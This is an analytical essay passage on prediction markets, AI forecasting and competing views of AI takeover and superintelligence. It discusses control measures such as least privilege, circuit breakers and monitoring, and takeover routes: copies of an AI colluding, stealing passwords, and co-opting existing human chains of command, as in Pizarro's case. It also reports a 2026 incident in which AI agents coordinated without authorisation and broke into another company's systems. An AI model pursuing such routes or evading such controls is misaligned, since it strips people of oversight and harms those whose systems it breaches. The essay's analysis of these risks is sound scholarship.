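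Thiokol's shares may have fallen further than the other contractors' because it was smaller and depended more on the shuttle, so it had more to lose whoever was at fault. According to *efficient markets and challenger* (2016), it had about twice as much shuttle revenue. James Surowiecki, who made the case famous in his book *The Wisdom of Crowds*, accepted that these differences might explain part of the larger fall. But he noted, in a comment on the blog post *Crowds and market caps* (2005), that Thiokol also made airbags, salt and chemicals.

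A rough calculation supports Surowiecki. If investors had suspected all four companies equally and Thiokol was twice as exposed, its shares should have fallen by about 6% when the others fell by 3%. They fell by about 12%. Another study, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency*, also found that the market identified Thiokol as the company most likely to suffer, but that this took days. However, this is a single event with four suspects, so a market that picked at random would have had a one in four chance of being right, and writers would probably not have retold the story if Lockheed's shares had fallen most.

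Even if the market did identify the culprit, some trader may have known at least as much as its price reflected. Thiokol's engineers had argued against the launch the night before because they feared the seals would fail in the cold. Anyone who had heard about that argument knew more than the share price ever reflected. The case is better evidence that a market can identify a culprit faster than a committee can.

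### Election markets

Elections allow repeated tests of market forecasts. In the Iowa Electronic Markets, which the University of Iowa has run since 1988, people can invest up to $500 of real money in contracts on election results. One kind of contract pays a cent for each percentage point of the vote a party gets, so a price of 52 cents is a forecast that the party will get 52% of the vote.

Berg, Nelson and Rietz, in *Prediction market accuracy in the long run*, compared the Iowa prices with 964 national polls from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. The market was closer to the final result 74% of the time. More than 100 days before the vote, it did significantly better than the polls in every election. Its advantage was small over the last five days, when the market was off by 1.20 percentage points on average and the polls by 1.62.

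The comparison is a bit unfair to the polls, because a poll in June measures what voters think in June and isn't a forecast for November. Early leads tend to shrink, and anyone can correct for that. The political scientists Robert Erikson and Christopher Wlezien did so in 2008 and found that the corrected polls were more accurate than the market. So the Iowa traders were good at interpreting polls, but it isn't clear that they knew anything that a careful reader of polls didn't.

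Prediction markets have since become a large business but don't seem to have become more accurate as they grew. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied more than 2,500 political markets from the 2024 American campaign. Prices pointed to the right outcome in 93% of markets on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt was the smallest and limited how much each person could bet, while Polymarket was the largest. The sites listed different questions, and some may have been harder, so these percentages don't reliably rank the sites' accuracy. But prices for the same contract also differed between sites, so they can't all have been the best estimate.

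In 2024, a French trader who called himself Théo behaved as Grossman and Stiglitz's model suggests. He thought ordinary polls were underestimating Donald Trump, so he paid for private polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote. He then bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump through Polymarket and made about $85 million. He would have had no reason to buy those polls if the market price had already reflected their results.

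### Manipulation and insider trading

When newspapers quote prices as forecasts, people have a reason to distort them. In a laboratory experiment, Robin Hanson and colleagues (2006) paid some traders to push the price in one direction. The price stayed as accurate as before because the other traders expected this and traded against them. The University of Iowa's *New study looks at why it's difficult to manipulate prices* mentions two researchers who tried and failed to manipulate the Iowa market in 2000, though such attempts can move prices briefly.

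In a larger and less reassuring experiment, Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi (2025) made random trades in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, and could still see the effect on prices 60 days later. The effect had partly faded by then, and it was weaker in markets with more traders. Many questions attract only a handful of people, so nobody may notice a wrong price or bother to correct it. Trading volume isn't a reliable sign of a healthy market either. Researchers at Columbia University estimated in 2025 that about a quarter of all trading on Polymarket was people trading with themselves or with partners to make the market look active.

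Sometimes it is easier to change the event people are betting on than to change the price. In October 2025, people were betting on which words would come up in an earnings call at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company. Its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended the call by reading out a list of the words. This did no harm, but a general who had bet enough money against a ceasefire would have a reason to keep fighting.

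Insider trading makes prices more accurate because it brings real information into them. In the hours before María Corina Machado won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2025, her chance on Polymarket rose from about 4% to more than 70%. In January 2026, an anonymous account made more than $400,000 by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, shortly before American forces captured him. The bettors may have been lucky, but if they had inside information, these prices moved towards the truth because one person already knew it.

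A market whose prices reveal secrets this way is useful to anyone watching, including the enemy. It could also drive away the people it depends on. Suppose you make $1 bets at even odds, and an insider takes the other side of one in ten of them and always wins. You would have to win nearly 56% of the others to break even. Traders with small, honest pieces of information can't expect to do that, so they leave, and the price ends up reflecting only what insiders know.

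### AI forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts on the same questions. Researchers usually score these forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If you say 70% and the event happens, you score 0.09, and if it doesn't, you score 0.49. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

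In 2024, Danny Halawi and colleagues built a system that searched the news and then made forecasts with a language model. It scored 0.179, where lower is better, while the crowds on five forecasting sites, including Polymarket and Manifold, scored 0.149. Averaging the system's forecasts with the crowd's gave 0.146, slightly better than the crowd alone, so the system was worse overall but must have added something the crowd had missed.

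Language models quickly narrowed the gap with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. In October 2025 the best model scored 0.101 on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models have improved a lot since then, so they may well have caught up already.

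Matching superforecasters is different from beating a market, however. A model that can see the market price will score well by repeating it. To show that it can improve on the price, it has to make forecasts that differ from the price before anyone knows the outcome, and those forecasts have to turn out more accurate. The most convincing test is whether it can make money by trading, after fees.

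If an AI can forecast better than the market, its owners will probably let it trade, and its forecasts will then become part of the price. It is therefore a bit misleading to treat AI and markets as rivals, because a market price can stay worse than an AI's forecasts only if nobody bets on them. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, cheap AI research lowers c, the cost of becoming informed, which makes prices more informative. If c were halved in the earlier example, someone who only looks at the price would be off by about $10.50 instead of $11.

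But markets gain from having traders who make different mistakes, and copies of one model tend to make the same ones. If n forecasters each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two of their errors is r, then:

typical error of the average = s × √(r + (1 − r) / n)

If 100 forecasters are each typically off by 10 percentage points and their errors are independent, their average will typically be off by only 1 point. With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, it will be off by 4.6 points, and with a correlation of 0.5, by 7.1. At a correlation of 0.5, going from 100 forecasters to a million would hardly help. A market full of AI traders could therefore have better traders and still gain much less from combining their judgments if their errors are correlated. The nine AI agents that all sent their jobs to the same places had a similar problem.

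### Whose wants count

The outcomes a market steers toward depend on money as well as knowledge. Sunder notes that efficiency measures the total gain, regardless of who gets it. The gain is in dollars, and a buyer's value for something is the most she would pay for it, which depends on how much money she has.

Suppose an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice as much money. Two people who would benefit equally from a medicine will then be willing to pay for it in proportion to their wealth. A person with $1 million will be willing to pay 100 times as much as a person with $10,000, so the same need has 100 times the weight in the market. If one dose is left, the efficient outcome is to give it to the rich patient, even if the poor one needs it 50 times as much.

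This can happen with food. The Bengal famine of 1943 killed between two and three million people. The economist Amartya Sen argued that Bengal had only about 5% less food than the average of the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. Prices had soared during the war and farm labourers' wages hadn't kept up, so the food went to people who could pay. Other historians think the harvest was much worse than Sen believed, and that the government worsened the famine by restricting trade and seizing boats. But if Sen was at least partly right, people starved because of how a price system distributed food, much as they did under China's grain quotas.

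Wealth affects forecasts too. If traders bet in the way that makes their money grow fastest in the long run, the price of a contract is the average of their beliefs, weighted by their wealth. Say one trader has $900 and thinks an event is 60% likely, while another has $100 and thinks it is 90% likely. The price will be 63 cents, close to the rich trader's opinion.

An advantage of this weighting is that it shifts toward traders who turn out to be right. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with $857 and the second with $143, so the second trader's influence grows. Their shares of wealth change exactly as a statistician would update the probability that each trader has the better theory. A market can therefore give more weight to better forecasters without anyone keeping a record. But this works slowly, and only if the money came from forecasting, because someone who inherited a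 billion dollars can move the price from the first day.

### Is a market intelligent?

On the working definition, a market can be intelligent only if it has goals. A company's board can decide to switch from making cars to making batteries, but nobody decides what the tin market is for. Economists can describe the market's result as though it were maximising a weighted sum of everyone's satisfaction, with larger weights for richer people. But if the government taxes the rich and gives the money to the poor, the weights change, and the outcome is just as efficient under the new ones. Rich people may resist the tax, but the price system has no mechanism for preserving the old weights.

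Markets find ways round obstacles, a feature people associate with having a goal. If a tin mine closes, tin arrives from another mine or factories use aluminium instead. Yudkowsky's idea of an optimisation process fits this better than the idea of an agent does, because a market, like evolution, can optimise without wanting anything. Measured by results, a market is an extremely powerful optimisation process. Gode and Sunder's experiment suggests that quite a lot of that power comes from the market's rules and requires hardly any thinking by anyone.

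A prediction market comes closer to being intelligent, because people set it up to answer a question, and accuracy can serve as its goal. At its best it is epistemically efficient relative to nearly all of its users, who can't tell whether its price is too high or too low. But it has this capability on only one kind of task. Someone must first write a contract with a clear way to settle the question, and people also have to decide whether a different question would be better. If the market forecasts that a dam will probably burst, people still have to plan the repair, and they might not look at the price.

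A market price that is more accurate than any trader's estimate is real but fragile evidence that a group can have knowledge that none of its members has. Markets that direct production well also show that a system can shape the world without knowing or wanting anything. Neither ability makes a market intelligent under the working definition. The way markets direct production still matters for AI, because production follows the spending of whoever has the money. If automated firms came to own most of the money, they would have most of the say over what the economy produces.

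## AI systems: whether greater capability becomes control

Automated firms, in which AI does the jobs of both managers and workers, could come to control much of the economy just by selling things people want. Some writers expect a very capable AI to find a faster route to power. Others think people can keep control no matter how capable AI becomes.

### Capability and power

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor replace the word "intelligence" with "capability" and "power". They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have almost the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among these tools, so they compare it with people who have AI to help them, and see no useful sense in which it could be more intelligent than those people.

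That comparison may be right about who performs better, but it doesn't settle who decides. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that in chess, a human paired with a machine can hardly do better than defer to it. Suppose an AI answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. If the person always defers, the pair scores 95%. If the person overrules the AI in a random half of their disagreements, the pair scores 87.5%. Unless the person can tell which of the AI's answers are wrong, the best policy is to accept them all. "People with AI" would then always perform as well as AI alone, but they wouldn't control any of the decisions.

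Narayanan and Kapoor think few important tasks are like chess. When a task requires superhuman speed, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast parts and people stay in charge of the whole. In many other tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They add that persuasion experiments usually involve small requests, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, so success in them doesn't show that an AI could persuade a guard to open a door.

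The forecasting half of the prediction may soon fail, since the best models were already close to superforecasters in 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objected that evolution on the African savannah had no reason to produce the best possible forecasters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never claimed a biological limit. Better polls and software improve human forecasts too, and some of that software may be AI. This reply is fair, but it makes the prediction hard to test, because almost any advance in AI also strengthens the humans that AI has to beat.

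The AI Futures Project, which published the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, also defends the idea that one mind can be more intelligent than another. Nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, and anyone who ignored this would make bad predictions about both. This seems right, but it doesn't answer the point about power, because a less intelligent being can still hold power over a more intelligent one, such as the legal right to fire them.

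### Where to break the chain

Both camps accept roughly the same chain of events, in which AI becomes more capable, capability gives it power, and people lose control. Those who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they put their hopes in *alignment*, which means giving AI aims that don't conflict with ours. Narayanan and Kapoor want to intervene one step earlier. They expect capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but want to prevent them from turning into power.

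Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods for controlling AI come from ordinary engineering. Under the rule of *least privilege*, a system gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that books flights can't read payroll records. Circuit breakers stop a system that crosses a safety threshold, and designers can make actions reversible. Simple, reliable AI can monitor more capable but less reliable AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want people to approve every action, because the approver would start to approve actions without checking them, or the firm would lose to a less careful rival.

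They also argue that self-improvement can't remove limits that lie outside the system. An AI could rewrite its own code repeatedly and still not have the password to a bank account. But a more capable system might be better at stealing the password or persuading someone who has it to share it. Whether external limits hold therefore depends partly on the system's capability, because the limits are only as strong as the people and software that enforce them.

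Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect more from AI in the newest version of the argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, but they still expect organisations to set the pace of change. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years, so they ask how to make the trials faster. They also want institutions to reform and society to become more resilient, which would limit the damage when something goes wrong.

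Every bottleneck that reformers remove to get AI's benefits sooner is also a place where somebody could have said no. Faster drug approval may be well worth losing that check, but reformers can't then rely on the same office as a safeguard.

### Automated firms

Patel expects automated firms to win "in normal capitalist ways", so capability would matter through its effect on prices and costs. A human firm that wants a hundred more engineers has to find them, train them and persuade them to move. An automated firm can copy its best engineer, as long as it can pay for the computing power. If its manager learns something useful, every copy of the manager could have that knowledge the same day.

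Such a firm would also start with the legal rights of a company. Company law already grants these, so nobody would have to outwit a government to get them. Directors can delegate a great deal of authority inside a firm to an AI, even one that can't legally command an army.

Shareholders of an automated firm would keep legal control, since they could replace the AI, sell the company or close it. If they used these rights, automated firms would mainly make their owners more powerful. Farrell and Shalizi argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that artificial general intelligence offers no promise of a truly post-human bureaucracy. But legal control is less useful to owners who can't judge the advice they get. A shareholder who sees that every intervention lowers profits will probably stop intervening.

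Ordinary competition can also be harsh, as the East India Company's rule in India showed. Patel's account puts less emphasis on a single scheming machine, but it leaves open how much people would own or decide once automated firms had won.

### What a large lead might add

Several of Patel's critics think a capable enough AI wouldn't have to wait for decades of competition, partly because copies of it may cooperate better than people do. Human conspiracies tend to fail because members get scared, want a larger share or talk to the police. Copies with the same goal might have none of these problems. The experiments on AI teams are a reason not to assume this, but those teams failed at assigned work, and developers may be able to train such failures away.

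A company with a much better AI could also turn its technical lead into resources. It could sell the AI's services, trade on its forecasts or use it to invent products, then spend the money on more computing power, which would make the AI better still. The AI Futures Project expects this loop to happen first inside the AI companies, because they face little regulation and know how to use their own systems. It thinks a superintelligence could then reduce bottlenecks outside those companies by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

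The loop depends on two uncertain conditions. The company's lead has to last long enough to be useful, but rivals have often caught up within months. Other people must also keep selling it chips, electricity and land even as they see it pulling away from them. They might, because politicians want their own side to win. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha attributes both the panic and the hype about superintelligence to broken metaphors, but a government that believes the metaphor may still give a laboratory the resources to make it true.

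### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had heard Christiano and others argue roughly that a group needs more power than everyone else combined before it can take over. In 2020 he answered with three cases from the early sixteenth century in which small European forces defeated much larger societies. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said that he had since read more of the history and hadn't changed his overall opinion.

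Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*. Two years later he held the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with fewer than two hundred men. Between 1510 and 1515 Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, three of the most important ports of the Indian Ocean.

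The numbers are misleading because the Europeans had a lot of help. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox killed thousands in Tenochtitlán and weakened its army, and mentions the native groups that had allied with Cortés. Those allies supplied tens of thousands of fighters, so Cortés was leading one side in a war between Mexican peoples. The Incas had just fought a civil war. Kokotajlo replies that disease can't explain Afonso's success, because it gave the Portuguese no advantage in Asia. This is a good reply, but Afonso captured ports and mostly left the inland states alone. He also had a fleet, and a kingdom that could send him more ships.

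Success stories are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with several hundred men who had much the same weapons, horses and germs as Cortés's. About 300 of them marched inland, and four survived. Three famous conquests show that such conquests are possible, but estimating the chance of success also requires counting the expeditions that failed as Narváez's did.

Kokotajlo's cases show that a conqueror need not begin with more power than everybody else put together. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence was the advantage, because the Spaniards' steel, ships and experience of other wars were part of their position rather than their intelligence. Bourgon's analogy of the boats and guns has the same weakness.

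Pizarro's use of other people's authority is the most useful detail for thinking about AI. Atahualpa's subjects kept obeying him while he was captive, and filled a room with gold for his ransom. By seizing him, Pizarro gained the use of much of the Inca chain of command. An AI with few resources of its own could likewise look for people who already give orders, and for rivals who would accept its help against each other, and it would probably find some.

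### Losing influence without being outwitted

A third possibility is that people lose control gradually, without conquest or a brilliant AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to run. Some of our influence is explicit, as when we vote or boycott a shop. The rest is implicit. For example, an employer has to pay workers enough to turn up, and a state that taxes wages has a reason to keep its citizens alive, healthy and employed.

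Even very cruel governments have depended on their people. Mao's government took far too much grain from the countryside, but it couldn't let all the farmers starve, because they grew the grain. If machines did the farming, policing and accounts, a state could neglect its people indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the effect of this dependence is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it.

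"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that competition would remove human control step by step, even if no AI deceived anyone or wanted power. A firm that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may do better than one that waits for people to check, so rivals have to copy it or shrink. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and firms have less reason to consider what people want. The firms that gain can pay for lobbying and advertising that make the change harder for voters to reverse.

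A made-up example shows how this could go unnoticed. Two groups of firms start out equally rich. The careful group has people approve its major decisions and grows by 5% a year, while the other leaves everything to AI and grows by 10%. After 30 years the careful firms are 4.3 times as rich as before, but their share of the total has fallen from half to a fifth, so people may be living better than ever while deciding less and less. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of loss *relative disempowerment*.

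Some things, such as land, don't become more plentiful as the economy grows. In the example, total wealth rises almost elevenfold. If the price of land rises as much, the careful firms can buy only about 40% as much land as they could at the start, even though they have grown. If the same happened with food, energy and housing, the result could be *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy.

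Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to encourage firms to keep AI under control instead, since poorly controlled AI makes expensive mistakes. Their best evidence comes from self-driving cars. Waymo had a strong safety culture and became the leader in safety, while Cruise lost its licence after taking more risks, and Uber sold its self-driving unit. Markets can punish these failures because a crash is visible and the company pays for it. But gradual disempowerment involves no comparable accident. Each decision to delegate to AI may benefit the firm that makes it, while everyone else loses influence.

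*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that this kind of argument assumes AI will keep progressing while it displaces people, though the disruption might well interrupt that progress. Unemployed voters could tax or ban AI companies while they still have the power to. People who do no paid work also aren't always powerless. In many democracies, pensioners are among the best-protected groups because they vote and own property. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners still live among workers whom the state needs and who expect to retire themselves. Nobody knows how well votes and property would protect people if the state no longer needed people.

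### Evidence from 2026

Mathematics offers the clearest case of AI systems gaining capability without gaining comparable power. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The best human specialists had failed to prove it for 35 years. OpenAI (October 2026) published the proof, with a version that a computer can check, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The models gained no office, money or legal right from the proof, and OpenAI decided when to publish it.

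However, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, and about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. These are the expectations of people who chose to answer, and they may be wrong. But they fit the third possibility better than the other two, because AI seems to have weakened some people's position without gaining one itself.

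A computer can also check a proof, which isn't true of most routes to power. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's results on tasks that can be checked this way and on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by frontier agents. Winning an election or running a ministry looks much more like the open-ended tasks. But the gap may be temporary, and even an AI that isn't good at politics could help a skilled politician.

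Businesses have adopted AI much more slowly than its abilities have grown. A quarter of American businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) found that output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range over the previous two years. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

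These figures support Narayanan and Kapoor on the speed of adoption. They have argued since 2025 that giving people access to a system is different from changing how they work, and noted that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, less than 1% of its users used one on a given day. Radiology is another example. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, but Derek Thompson reported in May 2026 that their employment and wages were still rising. In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan says the reason doesn't seem to be that radiologists are better than AI at any identified task.

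But an average over the whole economy can't show what the boldest users are doing. The AI Futures Project thinks the pace depends on them, and is mainly concerned with the AI companies, the government and the military. It cites a survey that found 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. Bad publicity doesn't always slow adoption. In 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler" and its owner briefly took it down, but millions of people then went back to using it.

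The evidence on how much authority people have handed over to AI systems is poor, even for a profession as closely studied as medicine. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. Neither figure measures how often a doctor changes a treatment because the AI disagreed, which is what matters most here.

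Driverless cars are easier to observe, because they either have permission to drive or they don't. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reported that Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week and, by the company's own analysis, had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. California still barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. So a regulator could take authority back from a system that was, on this measure, safer than human drivers. This was relatively easy because only one company was involved, the cars were visible, and plenty of human drivers could take over. Withdrawing AI from a payments network or a hospital that had dismissed its old staff would be much harder.

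People don't always choose to hand over authority to AI systems. In July 2026, many AI agents coordinated without authorisation and broke into another company's systems. The incident is evidence that agents can work together against their operators' intentions, which Patel's critics had only assumed. It doesn't show that the agents could have kept any control they gained once people started looking for them.

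### What each view predicts next

These views are easier to test against the next few years than against the past year, because they imply different outcomes as AI improves.

| View | What should happen next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Change takes decades, and more and more human work consists of specifying and supervising what AI does | Firms that stop supervising AI do better for years, without costly failures |
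| Patel | Automated firms take markets from human ones through lower costs and better products | Automated firms stay small because customers, lenders or regulators insist on people |
| AI Futures Project | AI starts improving itself within 2 to 10 years of 2025, and the results sweep away most bottlenecks | AI automates most AI research, but its influence outside the laboratories hardly changes |
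| Kulveit and colleagues | Labour's share of income falls towards zero, and institutions respond less to what people want | People earn much less of the total but keep as much say over laws and spending |

Several of these predictions could come true together. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right about the pace for two decades, after which automated firms could win in the way Patel describes and produce the result that Kulveit and colleagues fear. The AI Futures Project's prediction is the hardest to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's, and they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

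Labour's share of income is the easiest of these quantities to follow. Kulveit and colleagues wrote that it had stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century. On a narrower measure, employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter of 2026, and the International Business Times (December 2026) reported that 2026 was on track to be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929. The fall is consistent with gradual disempowerment, but a boom in profits would have the same effect on one year's figures even if AI had replaced nobody.

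## How researchers and lawmakers define superintelligence

Researchers and lawmakers disagree about what would count as superintelligence, so it will be hard to tell when it has arrived. Some compare a system's thinking with that of a person or an organisation. Others look at what a system could do to the world. By that standard, a system can qualify partly because of its position.

### Better than any person

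The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the best-known early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). An ultraintelligent machine, he wrote, "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this repeated improvement an intelligence explosion.

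Good's definition mostly leaves out the power that comes from holding a position. Deciding what order to give an army is an intellectual activity, but having an army that obeys isn't. Good also treated control as a separate matter, so a machine could be ultraintelligent whether it was docile or rebellious. He thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

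The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things that no individual can, he didn't consider them intellects, and they are much worse than a person at many things, such as holding a conversation. By this definition, Exxon's ability to negotiate with states as a peer, which impressed Kuipers, does not make it a superintelligence.

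In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and distinguished three forms:

- A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster.
- A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains.
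- A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer.

A mind that thinks 10,000 times as fast as a human does about 27 years of human thinking in a day. If it needs planning permission for a laboratory and the council takes three weeks to decide, it waits the equivalent of 575 years. Speed is therefore most useful for work the mind can finish alone, such as a mathematical proof. A powerful position is useful to such a mind largely because it gets other people to respond sooner.

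Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence can reflect a group's position, such as its wealth, as well as its intelligence, because a group can improve its performance by paying for more members. The definition limits this by requiring the group to vastly outperform every existing cognitive system. The Soviet state contained millions of minds, but it couldn't meet that requirement in its day because it was itself an existing system. A future organisation could meet it, and some of its superiority might then come from a large budget.

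The quality form is the hardest to imagine, because making people think faster or adding more people wouldn't produce it. A chimpanzee that thought a thousand times faster still wouldn't learn algebra. Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so they differ mainly in what they can do at first.

Bostrom kept power out of all three. He used a separate term, *decisive strategic advantage*, for a lead in technology and other resources big enough to dominate the world completely. He then argued over several chapters that a superintelligence could gain one through skills such as hacking, strategy and social manipulation. Keeping the two separate seems right, because someone who rejects the argument about power can still use the definition.

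Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold with a scale in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" one the 90th and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Morris and her colleagues rate narrow and general systems separately, and only a general system at the top level counts as ASI. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman but narrow.

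Their top level is less demanding than Good's or Bostrom's definition in that a system only has to beat the best person, not beat them by a lot. It is still extremely demanding, because nobody is the best at everything. If five skills were unrelated, only one person in 10 billion would be in the top 1% at all of them, and fewer than 10 billion people are alive. Human skills are correlated, so a few such people probably do exist, but hardly anyone could be in the top 1% at fifty skills. A general system at the virtuoso level, one level below superintelligence, would therefore be unlike any living person.

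Morris and colleagues account for a system's position better than Good or Bostrom do. They rate a system by what it can do, even if nobody has deployed it, and use a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from a simple tool to an independent agent. Suppose one copy of a model answers questions and another runs a company. Both get the same capability level, since giving the first copy the second one's job wouldn't make it more intelligent, but they get different autonomy levels.

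### Better than an organisation

Genewein and colleagues use a stricter definition. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, and they include Legg and Hutter, whose measure of intelligence they use as an informal basis. They use "AGI" for a system roughly as intelligent as the median person. An ASI must outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. It may consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so comparing it with groups means they don't have to decide whether it is one mind or many.

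To make this concrete, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. An ASI has to reliably outperform such a group in a tenth of the time or less. Even 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 years of work, and the ASI would have to do better within one year.

The 2010 date is meant to solve a problem with any comparison between AI and people. Better tools and textbooks make people more capable, so the human standard keeps rising. In the extreme case, people could match an ASI on any task by building one and giving it the task. Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison, between AI and people who have AI to help them, has this problem. Fixing human technology at 2010 avoids it, because 20,000 experts with 2010 computers presumably couldn't build an ASI within ten years.

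Genewein and colleagues set the human side of the comparison at the best a large group could achieve, whether through one brilliant individual or a team of the ideal size. This accounts for cases like Go, where a crowd of 20,000 players would be little better than its strongest member. They also assume good coordination, which real groups, such as Stasser and Titus's students, often lack. This standard is therefore well above the performance of a typical large company.

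Nobody can run this test, because it would involve sending experts back to 2010. The nearest substitute is to solve a problem that a whole field has tried and failed to solve. OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture is an example, but far fewer than 20,000 people had worked on that problem, and an ASI has to solve such problems in virtually every field.

*Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned about superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". A system can be a thousand times as fast as a person, or run as a thousand copies, in a clear sense, but it is unclear what "a thousand times smarter" means, because neither IQ nor any other scale in use gives such a ratio a meaning.

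Genewein and colleagues consider an alternative definition, "human obsolescence". A system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as it did with a large group of people.

They reject this for two reasons. It is probably a stricter standard, perhaps much stricter, because people who use AI to extend their own abilities might keep contributing long after the system had overtaken any group working without AI. It could also lead readers to conclude, wrongly, that people would no longer be needed. Even if people couldn't improve the system's thinking, someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

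The second reason is an objection to the name, so a better name would fix it. A stronger objection is that the test's result depends on what people happen to know. Suppose an AI is a far better doctor than any human, but a nurse knows that a patient has secretly stopped taking his pills. The AI and the nurse together will treat him better than the AI alone, so the AI fails the test in that case. The nurse can improve the treatment without being cleverer than the AI, because her position gave her information it lacked.

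The test can also be too easy to pass. An AI that answers 95% of questions correctly may be only slightly better than the best human experts, yet it gains nothing from a partner who can't tell which of its answers are wrong.

The result of their preferred test also depends on position, because running millions of copies takes a lot of chips. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year, so a workload that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. If a model could beat the 20,000 experts only when its owner spent $1 billion on running copies, a rich government would have a superintelligence at once, while a university department with the same software might have to wait six years. The test therefore counts computing power as part of intelligence, though it presumably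 excludes legal authority and allies.

The authors describe an ASI as "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", since physics and the theory of computation would still limit it. They don't assume it could cure ageing or upload a human brain.

### Better at prediction and steering

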